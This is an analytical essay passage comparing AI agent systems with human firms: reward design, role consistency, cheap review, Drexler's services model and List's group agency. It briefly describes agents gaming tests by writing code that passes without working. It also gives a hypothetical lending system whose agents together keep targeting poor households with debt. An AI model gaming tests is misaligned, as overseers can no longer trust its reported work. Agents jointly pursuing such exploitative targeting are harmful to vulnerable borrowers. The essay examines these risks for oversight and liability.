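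AI agents have no wages or careers to protect, so they have no private interest in misleading their employer, unlike a division manager who wants a bigger budget or a football cutter paid by the piece. This removes a major source of the conflicts that Cyert and March described. But as Xian and colleagues point out, a reward function takes the place of an employment contract, and a reward can be as badly chosen as a bonus. If developers reward an agent for passing tests, it may learn to write code that passes them without working, much as a plant manager with a production bonus neglects maintenance. Agents also lack the safeguard that fear of prison provides when it leads an employee to refuse an illegal order, as it sometimes might.

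Models are also worse than people at staying in a role. Xian and colleagues cite evidence that models' behaviour in their assigned roles becomes inconsistent over several rounds of conversation. They also note that models lack the developmental history behind human social behaviour. In Simon's theory, training, habit and loyalty keep people's decision premises stable. A program can restate an agent's role before every task, which should help, but experienced employees keep to their roles without needing such reminders.

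AI agents can review work cheaply and quickly. If a human reviewer costs $500 per project, taking a majority vote of three and stopping once the outcome is certain costs nearly $1,200 on average in the earlier example. At 50 cents per review, a company could ask 101 agents for about $50. The extra reviews make the system more reliable, but most of them add very little if the agents tend to make the same mistakes.

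Finally, human organizations have had a long time to learn what works. DuPont set up its divisions only after heavy losses, and other companies could learn from it. AI organizations are only a few years old, and a designer who copies a company's job titles may not know which of its practices made it work. Sohl-Dickstein suggested testing whether institutions that have survived longer are more coherent than others of similar intelligence, but he didn't have the data. But designers can copy a successful AI organization exactly, whereas a shortage of relatives to manage new plants limited the growth of well-run Indian textile mills. They can also run thousands of trials in the time a firm needs for one reorganization. The designs that survive will be good at whatever the trials reward, so trials that measure only profit may select for organizations that ignore everything else.

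### Goals that people can read and goals that nobody holds

If rules in code and easy review do make AI systems coherent, it matters whether people can see and change those systems' goals. When a company writes into a procedure that it will spend up to $300,000 to prevent an injury, its owners can read that figure and raise it to $400,000, but a trained model has no such line for people to read or edit.

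Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed thinking of advanced AI as a large collection of services that each perform particular tasks, instead of as one agent with a broad goal. He argued that such a collection isn't equivalent to a utility-maximizing agent, even if each part is rational, and that the services can check each other. In a later essay, he called for "open agencies", in which people guide AI systems that plan and carry out consequential tasks, as an alternative to opaque, unitary agents.

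*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written more than four years after the report, still agrees with much of it but says it neglected foundation models, which developers train once and then use for many tasks. The essay took the report to imply that developers would train a separate model for each task. If many services instead run on the same model, they are more likely to share mistakes and less able to catch each other's.

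Drexler's argument that combining services doesn't produce a maximizer also becomes less reassuring the better the procedures work. A firm that charges every division the right shadow price can divide its money exactly as a single maximizer would, although no division manager is trying to maximize the firm's total earnings. Drexler wrote that avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour needs further study.

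People can read every rule and still not understand what the rules do together. Staff at the airline could read its pricing code, but in the simulation, deleting the fares that looked too low would have reduced revenue. People could make an AI system worse in the same way by editing one procedure at a time.

More worryingly, procedures could produce a goal that no component holds. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, defines an agent as something that has beliefs and goals and can act on them. He argues that firms and states can be agents, and that we can even think of them as AI systems that run on people instead of electronics. The relation between a group's attitudes and its members' can be so complicated that, in extreme cases, the group acts on an attitude that none of its members holds.

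Suppose a lender uses three AI agents. One finds households likely to answer an offer, another sets terms that most of them will accept, and a third moves the advertising budget to areas with the most repeat business. None has the goal of keeping poor households in debt, but if those households refinance most often, the system will keep targeting them. Asking each agent about its goal wouldn't reveal the pattern, and replacing a model wouldn't stop it if the new one got the same instructions. An auditor would have to watch the whole system, for example to see whether it finds similar customers elsewhere when a regulator bans the loans in one town.

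List acknowledges that the parallel is imperfect. A group's decisions depend on its members' attitudes, while people only design and operate an AI system, so the theorems about group judgments don't apply to a single AI. They do apply to a group of agents that vote. Such a group could approve a plan that every agent in it would reject, as the three employees approved the guard that each of them would have rejected.

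When nobody holds the goal, it may also be unclear whom to blame. List discusses the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but no one bore legal responsibility in proportion to the harm. List thinks regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if developers build it to act as a moral agent or somebody has agreed to take on the liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* replies that requiring moral AI is too demanding, and that there are other ways to check an AI system's quality. It also argues that a liability agreement closes the gap in responsibility only if there is an independent reason to hold the group responsible. The lender probably meets this condition, because it chose the three agents, gave them their instructions and kept the profit.
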